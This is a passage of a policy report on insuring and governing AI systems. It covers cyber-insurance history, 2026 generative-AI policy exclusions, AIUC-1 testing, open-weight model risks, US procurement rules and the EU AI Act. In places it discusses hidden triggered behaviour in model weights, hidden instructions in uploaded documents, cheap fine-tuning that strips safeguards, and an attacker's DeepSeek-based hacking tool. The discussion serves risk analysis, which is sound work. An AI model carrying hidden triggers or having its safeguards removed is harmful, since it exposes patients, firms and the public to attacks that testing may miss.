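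Trout finds much less potential for insurers to help with product accidents and small risks, because market forces already reinforce the threat of a lawsuit. A vendor whose assistant misquotes bills will lose hospitals as customers whether or not it has insurance. Most of the billing assistant's likely failures are like this. Insurers can still help somewhat where buyers know less about a product's dangers than its seller does. Patients, for example, know almost nothing about how the group tested its assistant.

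Even for catastrophes, Trout doesn't expect insurers to reduce risk on their own. Competing insurers may underprice a risk to win customers, or help customers appear more careful than they are. He proposes a law requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic harm, preferably through one specialized insurer that they own together. The law would bar them from using a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), did not fund the paper. AIUC sells cover to ordinary AI businesses, so his conclusion doesn't especially serve its interests.

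The argument about product accidents applies less well to open-weight models, because their developers don't lose a sale when a free user is unhappy. An insurer could put pressure on a developer instead, but only if the developer needed liability cover for the model, and a developer whose licence disclaims liability has little reason to buy it.

### What cyber insurers achieved

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the hope that insurers would promote good security much as fire insurers had promoted sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and offer discounts for them. They could also revise their policies every year, far faster than a government could pass rules.

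The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers learned little about the risks they covered. They asked customers whether they encrypted data, updated software, had a plan for incidents and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have old accounts protected only by a password. In 2019 and 2020, insurers were surprised by a wave of claims for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers then raised premiums sharply, which suggests that their earlier prices had not reflected the risk.

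Insurers did come to require some controls. Multi-factor authentication is the one that both sides of this debate mention. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s with helping make it an industry mainstay, while Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers sometimes demanded it but struggled to make sure customers kept it working. CSIS writes that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, but accepts that they were shallow and unevenly enforced. These accounts can all be true, because a questionnaire can lead thousands of companies to buy the same control without showing whether they switched it on everywhere.

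It is much less clear that attacks became rarer as a result. Schwarcz and Wolff base their case on how insurers behaved and don't compare breach rates at insured and uninsured companies. Insurers' records would be the best evidence, but some insurers may avoid collecting detailed accounts of incidents because people suing their customers could obtain them. The lower claims among British firms with Cyber Essentials certificates are weak evidence at best.

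A fall in claims would also be hard to interpret, because insurers can reduce what they pay without preventing any attacks. Cyber insurers cap how much cover they sell, and many exclude attacks by foreign states. CSIS adds that insurers may have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

### The exclusions of January 2026

Most American businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which covers lawsuits over injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. Many insurers build these policies from standard forms by the Insurance Services Office, which belongs to the data company Verisk and is unrelated to the body that publishes ISO/IEC 42001. Until recently the forms didn't mention AI, so the policies may have covered AI-related claims by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when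 insurers discovered they were covering hacking losses they had never priced.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, whose wording PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to injury or damage from a company's products and finished work. Its text, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses".

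The hospital group's assistant fits that definition, and so would one built on a closed model. If the group's policy included CG 40 47, the policy would not cover a claim by the family of the patient with chest pain, however many tests the assistant had passed. The group would be covered only if another of its policies applied. CSIS reports that standalone cyber policies still generally cover privacy breaches involving AI, so the group might be covered if one patient saw another's bill.

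The words "arising out of" could exclude much more. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim. Some insurers have written even broader exclusions for other kinds of policy. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so by CSIS's reading a plaintiff's weak allegation could trigger it. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it also applies when a customer fails to spot AI-generated content from someone else.

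Nobody knows how many businesses have these exclusions. Rosanes reports a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 state filing records by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. But these are permissions to use an exclusion, and an insurer that files in forty states can produce forty records. CSIS says regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, but that AIG, one of the companies that filed, has no current plans to use its exclusion. Verisk's vice president for liability told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms.

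Insurers may limit their AI exclusions if these drive customers away. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The law firm Haynes Boone tells policyholders that exclusions may be negotiable, though this probably helps a large hospital group more than a ten-person clinic.

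An exclusion eliminates moral hazard because the hospital group again pays for every failure and would therefore hire the nurse from the earlier example. However, the exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to ask about the assistant, and it applies equally to a group that runs 473 test messages after each change and one that runs none. If the group cannot pay a large judgment, the patient's family bears the loss.

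### Who pays for the assistant's failures

Whatever the hospital's policy covers, the bill often reaches somebody other than the party best able to prevent the failure.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses a message about chest pain. | The hospital group | The group or its insurer. If the policy excludes AI, the group alone. |
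| Fine-tuning weakens the model's caution, and the contractor skips the tests. | The contractor | The group first. It can recover the money if the contract allows it and the contractor can pay. |
| A host serves a more compressed version without notice. | The host | The group first, then the host up to any limit in its contract. |
| The developer released a model with hidden behaviour that no test found. | The developer | The group or its insurer, because the licence disclaims liability. |

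Customers of closed models aren't much better off for most of these harms. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the hospital group spent $40,000 on OpenAI's models in that time, it could recover at most $40,000 from OpenAI towards a claim over a patient's death. OpenAI and other large providers do promise to cover some intellectual property claims, but the group doesn't get that protection if it downloads a model.

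Insurance can help most in the second row. If the group requires its contractor to carry cover that includes AI, the contractor's insurer has a reason to ask about the skipped tests. But a certificate showing "general liability insurance" is no longer enough, because the policy may contain the CG 40 47 exclusion. The group should ask to see the policy's exclusions.

### Policies written to cover AI

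A few companies now sell the AI cover that general policies are dropping. Munich Re has sold a performance guarantee called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and customer agree on an error rate for a particular use of AI, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Armilla AI sells cover of up to $25 million per customer for failures such as inaccurate output, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven kinds of policy in June, according to CSIS. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC later added it to its intellectual property policy, following Beazley. Before covering a company, Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how it governs its AI.

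These limits are small compared with the largest lawsuits against AI companies, but most hospitals' claims over a billing assistant would be well below $25 million. For a small business, price and availability are probably bigger problems. Rosanes says that no admitted product (one whose terms state regulators have approved) replaces the coverage that the new exclusions remove.

The performance guarantee is the most promising of these for safety. Much like the hospital group's acceptance test, it sets a measurable target, with a financial consequence if the system misses it. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price such narrow guarantees, because they concern one task in a setting where AI has been in use for some time, but they doubt that the same method extends to the wider harms that people hope liability insurance will prevent. It is far easier to agree on an error rate for reading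 mortgage documents than on one for "harmful advice".

### AIUC-1 and its tests

AIUC has also written AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with more than fifty controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability. An outside auditor examines a company once a year, with technical tests every quarter in between. Schellman, the firm that audited IBM, was the first accredited auditor. The security controls include adversarial testing and safeguards against hidden instructions, so an auditor would check whether an uploaded insurance letter could mislead the billing assistant.

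That makes an AIUC-1 certificate more informative about how a product behaves than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Companies under the card networks' rules tend to let controls lapse between annual assessments, a problem the quarterly tests also address. But the tests are expensive, and Aguardic, a vendor in this market, describes the six requirements it counts as calling for quarterly outside assessments as the costliest part of the standard. A contractor that fine-tunes its model every month could still release two untested versions between assessments.

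The certificate comes with insurance. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that Lovable, which makes a coding tool, obtained a certificate backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London and was targeting corporate purchasing departments. Insurance partly answers the complaint that companies pay their own certifiers, because an insurer may have to pay if a certified product fails. Companies still hire their own testers under AIUC-1. AIUC wrote the standard, earns money when companies adopt it and may not bear the losses, so a buyer should ask how much of any claim AIUC and the Lloyd's underwriters would each pay.

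### How insurers treat downloaded models

No insurer appears to have published an application form with different questions for self-hosted or fine-tuned open-weight models, and the public descriptions of AIUC-1 don't mention one. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires due diligence on the providers of underlying models, covering matters such as data handling and security, and criteria for when to process data on the company's own premises. Both requirements are relevant to the hospital group, but a question about data handling makes sense for a provider that receives patients' text, and Alibaba doesn't receive what the group types into a downloaded copy of Qwen.

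The closest thing to separate treatment is an optional addition to a cyber policy from the insurer AXA XL. CSIS says it covers data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not those using services such as ChatGPT. CSIS thinks insurers find it easier to judge a company that controls its model, because they can check where the training data came from and how the company tested the result. The hospital group falls between these two cases because it controls the weights and can test them, but knows the source of only the billing conversations that its contractor added. It would be better for the group and its insurer to agree in writing, before a claim, whether a fine-tuned copy of Qwen counts as the group's "own" model.

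The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a standard from outside insurance, counts anyone who develops, trains and distributes fine-tuned models as a model provider, alongside developers of the original models. An insurer that borrowed this definition could ask the hospital's contractor the same questions it would ask a developer. That would be sensible because the contractor made the version that patients will use.

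Self-hosting could make an insurer's work easier, because the hospital group can give its insurer the fingerprint of the exact file it runs and its test results. But the insurer would then expect to hear about changes. If the group's insurance application names one version and the contractor replaces it before an accident, the insurer may argue that it never agreed to cover the new one.

### Test scores instead of claims records

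Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, agree with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers' claims records will always lag behind AI agents. They propose that insurers set each customer's premium partly by testing its AI system, much as some cyber insurers use simulated break-ins. Insurers would also consider the system's safeguards and the industry it works in, and would retest as things change. Trout's co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

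This is the best available reply to the sceptics, but it depends on test scores predicting claims, which nobody has yet shown for AI. The medical Llama model's refusal rate varied so widely between public test sets that an insurer could rate it a good risk or a terrible one, depending on which set it used. An insurer can do better by writing tests for the customer's actual use, as the hospital group did for symptoms. It would then need enough customers with similar systems to learn whether those with better scores made fewer claims.

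Insurers don't seem to look closely at how their customers use AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that didn't mention AI agents. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents, though the two surveys asked different people different questions. A 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, quoted by CSIS, found that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI.

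In the longer run, Trout and colleagues want insurers to use data from cloud companies and model providers to monitor customers' AI use. The developer of a downloaded open-weight model has no such data, so the insurer would need the hospital group's own logs.

They also suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model's provider. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could bring thousands of claims at once. A defect in a popular open-weight model could do the same. The exclusion would protect insurers but leave the hospital group paying for the failures it can do least about. To use the exclusion, an insurer would have to show that the fault came from the original model rather than the contractor's fine-tuning, which is another reason for the group to keep logs and an untouched copy of the original.

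### Whether a discount pays for testing

These figures are illustrative. The hospital group pays $300,000 a year for liability and cyber insurance. Its insurer offers a 15% discount if an outside firm tests the assistant every quarter. The discount is worth $45,000, but the testing costs $120,000. A finance director who looked only at the premium would refuse, because the group would be $75,000 worse off.

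An insurer is unlikely to offer the 40% discount needed to pay for the programme. If it spends 60 cents of each premium dollar on claims, it expects to pay $180,000 a year for the group. To afford a $120,000 discount, it would need the testing to cut total claims, including those unrelated to AI, by two thirds.

The group might still save money overall, because it pays part of each loss itself. Suppose the assistant causes three claims a year and the group pays the first $50,000 of each. If testing prevents half of them, the group saves an average of $75,000 a year, which exactly covers the gap. An AI exclusion would increase the saving, because the group would then pay each claim in full.

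An insurer's testing requirement can give the group a much stronger reason to test than a discount can. If the assistant saves $450,000 a year and the insurer won't cover it without testing, the group has good reason to spend $120,000 on the tests to keep using it. The same applies if the group's board refuses to run an uninsured assistant. This works only if the insurer offers real cover in return for the tests, which the blanket exclusions do not.

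A vendor can spread the cost more easily. If it sells the same assistant to twenty hospitals, the programme costs $6,000 per hospital, and a certificate that helps win one more contract may pay for the whole programme. That is presumably why Lovable aims its certificate at purchasing departments. Only the hospital group uses its custom version, so it would save money by running the routine tests itself after each change and hiring outsiders mainly to attack the assistant.

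Some faults are cheapest to test for in the original model, where one set of tests could serve every company that downloads it. But an insurer's discount goes to the policyholder, so the hospital group would get the $45,000 and the developer would get nothing.

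## Harms and users outside the market, and what governments add

Insurance discounts reach only companies that buy policies. Many people who run open-weight models don't buy anything, so no insurer, auditor or customer asks them any questions. Buyers can make a model safer for everyone only if enough of its users are buyers, and some of the worst harms come from people who buy nothing.

### People who never meet a buyer's requirement

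Some people download a model to misuse it. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source tool for testing network defences, which ran on a DeepSeek model. Rejecting DeepSeek and vetting every supplier would not have protected a bank from this attack, because the attacker wasn't a supplier.

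Such attackers are getting better tools. The committee cites an American AI developer's report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model is about as good as Mythos Preview at writing complete programs that exploit security flaws. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview, a closed model, too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Its chairmen want restrictions on Chinese models, but the low estimate is plausible because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident.

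Hobbyists mostly harm nobody, but if one removes a model's refusals out of curiosity and uploads the result, criminals can use it without doing that work themselves. A ten-person clinic with no purchasing department may still benefit from safety work that larger hospitals required of a vendor if it buys that vendor's finished assistant. If its office manager instead downloads a model and follows an online guide, nobody requires the clinic to test it.

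Other companies could make safety demands but choose the cheapest option instead. They also weaken the demands of more careful buyers, because a host that spends money on testing has to charge more or earn less. If it charges more, companies that buy on price will leave it for a host that doesn't test.

### Why a buyer pays only for its own risk

Suppose filtering cyberattack material out of a model's training data would prevent $100 million a year of criminal damage, spread evenly over 100,000 organizations. The filtered model is slightly worse at programming, which costs each of the 1,000 businesses that use it $20,000 a year. Together they lose $20 million, a fifth of the damage prevented. But each business avoids only $1,000 of that damage, so each prefers the unfiltered model.

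A buyer that cared more about the public would have little effect. If the hospital group adds a filter and restricts what its assistant can read, it protects its own patients, but the file on Hugging Face doesn't change. If the group rejects the model, the developer loses no sale and criminals can still download it.

A cyber insurer pays when criminals break into its customers' networks, so it seems to have the same reason to prevent attacks that Trout's fire insurer, which covers most of the houses on a street, has to prevent fires. It can make a bank it insures install better defences, but it has no contract with the attacker or with a developer that never bought cover, unless a law compelled developers to insure.

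### Whether large customers improve the model for everyone

Developers usually publish the same weights for everyone, so a change made for banks and hospitals also reaches clinics and hobbyists. Careful buyers can prompt such changes even if they are a minority of users, as long as they matter enough to the developer's income or reputation.

Developers want businesses to accept their models. Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.ai (Zhipu's international name), has said that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". According to Lawfare, Chinese companies publish weights partly to build acceptance overseas. A developer with that aim has a reason to fix whatever puts foreign customers off. But poor safety may not put them off, since DeepSeek's results in the NIST tests didn't stop American companies from adopting Chinese models.

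There is less evidence that customers have changed a published model. Google and Meta loosened their licences for everyone to suit users, but those users wanted fewer obligations. The clearest safety change that reached everyone is Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot did this to limit misuse, and there is no public sign that customers asked for it. A threat from government may explain it at least as well. In July, shortly after the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly reviving plans to ban leading Chinese models because of cybersecurity concerns (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). K3.1 Pro followed in October.

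The argument is strongest for properties that buyers want for themselves, such as resistance to hidden instructions. Few businesses gain when a model refuses to help a stranger write an exploit, and a security company may want one that helps. People who use a model much as the developer published it, including many small firms and hobbyists, would therefore benefit most, while the victims of people who alter the model would benefit least.

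Researchers could test this by running the same safety tests on several generations of open-weight models and checking whether developers with many corporate customers improved faster on the properties those customers asked about. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### What the US government demands as a buyer

Governments are large customers too. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs many of the contracts through which federal agencies buy software. The February 2026 draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), defined "American AI Systems". According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses, the draft would have banned foreign AI, including open-source components, from work on GSA contracts. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments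 show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October. It covers a chatbot, agent or document tool that the government buys if a language model is a material feature and government data passes through it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A vendor that sells a billing assistant to a veterans' hospital under such a contract must comply whether it rents a closed model or runs Qwen on its own servers. The clause generally doesn't apply if only the vendor's own staff use Qwen and the government never gets access to it. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), a White House memorandum no longer in force, exempted common commercial products with AI inside, such as word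 processors, but GSA's clause expressly includes AI-enabled document tools.

Some of the terms resemble what the hospital group would want from a vendor. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated tests of a model's safety and truthfulness, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. A vendor that runs its own open-weight model can comply more easily than one that rents a model, because it decides when the model changes. But it has to test each new version to know whether the guardrails are weaker. Neither Will nor Wiley mentions a minimum score.

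The clause barely binds the developer of a downloaded model. Wiley describes a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract, and Alibaba handles none when a vendor runs Qwen on its own servers. The vendor must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and can show compliance partly through their attestations. According to Will, Nvidia had argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for confidentiality, but any hidden behaviour is in the model's weights, whoever handles the data.

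The final clause still contains requirements about foreign origin and control. Contractors needn't pass these on for a fully open model, whose developer publishes the weights, code and data, but open-weight models get no such exception. Few popular models are likely to qualify as fully open, because their developers usually don't publish the training data. The clause is also easy to undo. GSA issued it as a deviation from its regulations, so the agency can rescind it before completing a formal rulemaking, and one memorandum ended the earlier software attestation.

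A separate order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), made public in October, goes further by telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can request an exception if they have a compelling reason. DHS acted under a 2018 law that has a federal council review risky suppliers and recommend action. DHS can then exclude a supplier from civilian agencies, while other departments decide for defence and intelligence, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

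So federal rules reach an open-weight model inside a contractor's product, at least when it comes from DeepSeek. Contractors may have trouble working out how far the order extends. After an earlier order against the software company Acronis, the National Law Review wrote that contractors were left to speculate about what counted as prohibited "use". It is similarly unclear whether the DeepSeek order covers a model that an American company has trained on DeepSeek's answers without using its weights.

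### What the House committees recommended

The House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker want broader rules. Smalley reports that their November report makes 12 recommendations, including an AI bill of materials, a standard for where models come from, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure. The committees also want an American open-weight initiative and systematic tests of Chinese models.

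None of this is binding. Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China, already has a bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, but Congress had not passed it by October, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The bill would limit federal use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research, and create a public list of AI tools from those countries, according to a brief from the think tank FDD (2025).

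A mandatory bill of materials would help customers who are too small to demand one. But it would not identify a renamed derivative unless someone recorded the parent model, and most companies that receive software lists seem to make little use of them. The government could also penalize vendors that knowingly leave out a parent model, a power private buyers lack, and send a warning about a faulty model to every company that lists it.

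The bar on federal contract work could also affect people outside those contracts. A vendor that sells the same assistant to a veterans' hospital and to private clinics may not want to maintain two versions, so it might drop the Chinese model for everyone. This is the spill-over argument with a government as the large customer. The bar would change which models businesses use, but the Chinese model's weights would stay public and unchanged.

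The House Homeland Security Committee supports its case with the history of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks, but mostly small, rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. This is good evidence that a public warning alone may not change what small buyers do, but weaker evidence about the cost of replacing AI models, since DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost at once.

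Businesses that benefit from cheap models are resisting. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs across many industries (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Country of origin as a purchasing test

The first argument for judging a model by its country of origin is that a buyer's tests can't rule out hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger. The XZ attack showed how much depends on who publishes the code. An essay in War on the Rocks stresses that China's National Intelligence Law can compel Chinese companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with the state's intelligence work, even if they give their models away. An origin test is also easy to apply, since the ten-person clinic can usually find out who published a model even though it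 can't search the model for hidden triggers.

Much of the official case, however, concerns DeepSeek's service and app rather than its weights. DHS's order, as Bot Mutiny describes it, mainly discusses the company's servers in China, the personal data its service collects and flaws in its iPhone app. The War on the Rocks essay likewise warns about code and business plans reaching systems that Chinese security services can access. A copy of DeepSeek on the hospital group's own servers doesn't send patients' questions to China unless the software around it does. DHS also says the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", a risk that does apply to a downloaded copy.

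A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to how it behaves after customization. In Seth and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 4B refused fewer harmful requests than three American models before fine-tuning. After training on code, it refused 65.2% of them, compared with 51.1% and 13.6% for the two Llama models and 47.2% for Gemma. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results don't show that Qwen is the safer choice. But a hospital that chose Llama because it was American and skipped the tests could have ended up with a worse assistant.

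Customization can also change the behaviour that makes people worry about a model's origin. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the Chinese government censors. An origin-based ban that covered derivative models would treat the retrained version like the original. Any origin-based ban also gives Chinese developers no reason to fix the faults NIST found, because a company that fixed them all would still be banned.

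*EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that European Union agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. Running a model locally addresses the risk of sending data to its developer, but Ofonagoro stresses that agencies still need testing, access controls and oversight. The trials don't show that the models are safe or that the agencies will adopt them.

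An essay in Just Security similarly argues that the United States should build up evidence about Chinese models rather than ban them or ignore their risks. Origin seems a reasonable ground for testing a model harder and limiting what it can reach. It is also a reasonable ground for refusing a model where one hidden command could be disastrous, such as in a power grid's control system. For a billing assistant that can read only the logged-in patient's account, test results should count for more than origin.

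### What the EU's AI Act asks of open models

The EU's AI Act can impose requirements on developers that have no customers in the usual sense. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document how they built the models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, although a hospital or its contractor would find the information for companies especially useful.

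To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it sets limits based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Gemma 4, released under Apache 2.0, should qualify. Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to it. A developer that starts charging some of its users may therefore have to give more information to all the companies that build on its model.

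The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses one when its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models have to run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce serious risks to the public, and report serious incidents. These duties come closest to protecting the customers of those South Korean banks, because they concern harm to people who never bought or used the model.

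#### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that changes a model can take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the change takes more than a third as much computing as training the original did. If the company can't find out how much the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

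A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens processed. Suppose the hospital group's contractor trains an ordinary model with 30 billion weights on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That is 15 million tokens:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁶) = 2.7 × 10¹⁸ calculations

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², more than 12,000 times the computing the contractor used, so the contractor has no obligations under this rule. Yet fine-tuning on roughly the contractor's scale can badly weaken a model's refusals, as it did for Seth and colleagues' clinical assistant. The threshold is based on how much computing a company used, which is a poor guide to how much it weakened the safeguards. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes.

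#### Written agreements with suppliers

The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that decide which emergency patients to treat first but probably not those that answer questions about bills. If a European hospital group used its assistant to prioritize emergency patients, the group would become the provider of a high-risk system. The Act would then require the group and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the group needs to comply.

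Suppliers of free and open-source components don't have to sign such agreements, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the Act might therefore require the developer of an open-weight model to sign an agreement with the hospital group. It is unclear how a group that has only downloaded the model would get one, particularly from a developer that the Act excuses from informing companies that build on its model. The EU can publish voluntary template terms, which would help most where the supplier is a vendor or host that wants the business.

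The hospital would also have to wait, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and from August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until the rules apply, a European hospital has to get these promises through its own contracts, as an American one does.

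#### After the weights are public

The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, and it can order a developer to withdraw one. Such an order would work on a closed model, which the developer can switch off. In June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Zhipu couldn't switch off downloaded copies of its open-weight model, so a regulator worried about that model's hacking skills would have had to act before Zhipu published the weights.
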